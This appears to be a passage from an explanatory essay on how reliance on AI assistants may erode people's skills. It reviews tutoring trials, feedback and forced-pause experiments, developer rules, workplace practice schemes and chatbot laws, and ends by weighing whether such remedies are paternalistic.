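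The tutor, Khanmigo, probably contributed little, because students seldom used it. Among the students whose records Oreopoulos and Low could examine, 96% sent it at least one message in the second year. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to it.

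The programme costs about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring produces larger gains, of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, but costs several thousand dollars. The trial provides little evidence about whether the programme remedies dependence, however, because students who could not get Khanmigo to do their work could still paste their homework into another chatbot.

Students may use a tutor more if it starts the conversation. In a British trial with 165 students, the software opened a chat when a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding. An AI model drafted the tutor's messages, and an expert checked each one before sending it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports that these students did at least as well as students who chatted with human tutors. The experts approved 76% of the drafts after changing at most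 one or two characters. But a school that copied this design would still have to pay experts to read every message.

### Feedback on how people use the AI

Withholding answers has other drawbacks. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite research in which it discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which users got around the restrictions. The researchers therefore tested whether people would delegate less if they could still get any answer but saw what they gave up by delegating.

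In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only if they asked for one. After each problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. It described how they had just used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice in the next problem. Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for a complete answer. The points were not worth money.

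| Condition | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback averaged about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it. In the statistical model, feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, and both results would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

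Feedback raised people's scores only to the level of those who had practised without AI. There was also little harm to prevent, because the AI-only group did not score significantly lower than the group without AI. Fewer than 40% of participants in the AI-only group asked for even one complete answer, whereas 61% of the people with AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Requiring people to ask explicitly for a complete answer may therefore itself help protect them, although the two assistants and groups of people differed in other ways.

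Feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for several complete answers in a row. After asking for one complete answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Such repeated requests could start a dependence loop. But the experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether people would still read the feedback messages after a month.

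The points reward lowered overall use of the assistant but did not improve test scores. Charging more for help in the logic-puzzle experiment also seemed to reduce requests. A penalty on all requests may discourage useful questions as well as requests for answers.

### Interfaces that make people pause

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. People had to click to see the AI's suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The task was to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a substitute. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The analysis included 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. The table shows how they did on the first part of the task.

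| | No AI | AI advice with an explanation | AI advice with a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced pauses reduced agreement with wrong advice by 16 percentage points (0.36 standard deviations). When the advice was wrong, people who had to pause still did much worse than people without AI. The pauses did not improve overall performance, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. Buçinca and colleagues did not test participants without AI afterwards, so the study does not show whether pauses protect skills.

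A delay can't ensure that people think while they wait. *Who Thinks First?* describes an alternative in which they unlock the AI's functions gradually by working on the task.

Users may like protective designs less. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found the designs with a pause more complex, but their wish to use them often was only slightly lower, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.8, which was not a significant difference. However, the more participants liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs in this experiment as often frustrating or cumbersome, which is a stronger claim than the participants' ratings support.

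If such a design is optional, the people who most need it may be the least willing to use it. *Drag or Traction* (2026) observed six designers working with AI. One copied the AI's text word for word and rejected every attempt to slow the process down, though six people are too few to establish a pattern. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that feedback worked better for people who enjoy hard thinking, but their participants could not turn the feedback off.

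### What developers have reason to build

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", in which an assistant sometimes asks the user to complete a step, check a fact or narrow the request instead of answering at once. Developers could put this in the model's hidden instructions, as the recipe demonstration did, or reward it during training alongside helpfulness. The proposal rests on three toy examples with one model, and *Brainrot* says researchers still have to test the effects. The Khanmigo trial gives some reason for doubt, because that tutor asked students many such questions and mostly got very short replies.

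Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest that assistants should encourage users to stop, or should shut down after a certain time. Companies could do this easily, since many already cut off users of free plans to save money. But a time limit would apply equally to someone finishing an urgent job and someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot. A sudden cut-off could also distress the people who depend on the chatbot most.

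A company has little commercial reason to adopt either idea. If its assistant asks questions first, users in a hurry can switch to a competitor's, and a time limit reduces use. Any benefit to users' skills would go mostly to them and their employers. But a school that buys an AI tutor wants students to pass exams they take without it, which may be why companies have put the strongest protections in educational products. An optional study mode also lets a company offer protection without annoying other users, but a student who just wants the answer can leave it off.

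Some leading developers address reliance in the published rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting people's real-world ties to its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. The section discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

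These rules address dependence itself, not only errors. But one conversation often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether someone's reliance is harmful. Marta's request for a script looks the same whether it is her first or her hundredth. A published rule also doesn't show how the model behaves or what happens to its users over a year.

### What employers can do

Aviation has the best-known system of scheduled practice. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they take regular tests in a simulator. In 2013 the US aviation regulator also urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand more often. The difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots suggests that frequent practice matters, but it can't show whether three landings in 90 days are enough.

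Practice also has to include the part of the job that the machine took over. Steering by hand with every display switched on would do little to improve the thinking skills that Casner and colleagues found weak in pilots. Marta would learn little from typing a report herself if its content came from the assistant.

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for people who supervise AI agents. Staff would regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Employers would plant known errors in the agent's output, respond to missed ones with a break or retraining, and stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible. Unaided work is meant to preserve skill, while breaks and planted errors mainly help people catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues base these ideas on earlier research into automation and have not tested them together.

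Regular practice can reduce output only slightly. In the earlier example, Marta writes ten reports a week alone or fifteen with the assistant. If she works alone one day a week, she finishes fourteen, so the employer loses one report in fifteen. Even so, her employer may not want to pay for skills that she could take to a competitor. Aviation avoids this problem because the rules apply to every airline.

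An employer also needs to check what staff can do unaided, since normal output won't reveal a decline. A short test on new cases every few months would measure this directly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring how well people oversee AI is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Skill tests carry the same risk. If Marta's pay depends on the result, she has a reason to cram for the test and hide her difficulties, so her employer will learn less about her everyday skill.

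### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The Act also required companies to take measures to give staff enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems and easing the literacy requirement.

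The provision on automation bias mainly protects against errors. Literacy training might also affect how much people delegate, but someone who understands automation bias can still forget how to do the job. Neither the 2024 text nor the Commission's proposal requires employers to test what staff can do without AI.

The Act also bans some manipulative techniques. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that this ban would not cover addiction, because companies don't intend to cause it. They write that countries that have regulated AI, except China, have not directly addressed deskilling or addiction. China's 2026 measures on human-like chatbots cover mental health risk assessments, limits on usage time and reminders to users, though *Brainrot* calls their exact scope unclear.

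Since November 2025, New York State has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a similar reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both states also require operators to have procedures for responding to users who mention suicide.

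The reminders are closer to a remedy for dependence than anything in the European provisions, but they may not do much. Nadia talks to her chatbot for an hour each evening, so she would never reach the three-hour mark. People can also become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is an AI. None of these laws deals with someone like Ruth, who loses a skill while her assistant gives her correct answers.

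### Who decides which skills are worth keeping?

Critics can reasonably call many of these remedies paternalistic. If Marta would rather spend her evenings with her family than practise writing reports, a software company has no obvious right to make her practise. She knows her plans better than the company does, and her job may not need the skill in five years. If the company withholds an answer from a competent adult who understands what she loses by not practising, it replaces her judgement with its own.

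This objection is weaker when other people bear the risk. Passengers have an interest in whether their pilot can fly by hand, and patients have an interest in whether their doctor can find a polyp without AI, so regulators and hospitals can justify requiring practice. The objection is also weaker for children, because schools already decide that pupils should learn skills such as fractions, and a pupil can't easily judge the value of a skill she has never had.

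Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic, from the loss of broad abilities that many activities depend on, such as critical thinking. Losing those broad abilities would make people worse at judging what else they could safely hand over to AI, so people with very different goals have a reason to protect them. But there is still little evidence that AI causes this broader loss, so warnings and further research are easier to justify than restrictions on what adults can ask.

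An assistant that answers everything immediately isn't neutral either. Its developer chose that design, and an employer who requires staff to use it influences which skills they keep. The kind of feedback Maier and colleagues tested interferes less, because people can still get the answer, but it still encourages a particular choice. Participants saw a chart that placed their work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant", and it is easy to guess that "All with you" was meant to be the better end.

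Users could make more of these decisions themselves, in advance. Marta might tell her assistant that she wants to learn programming but doesn't care about formatting tables. It would format tables without comment but give her hints when she asks for a script. Before a deadline she could still ask for the complete script, and the assistant might briefly remind her of her goal before writing it.
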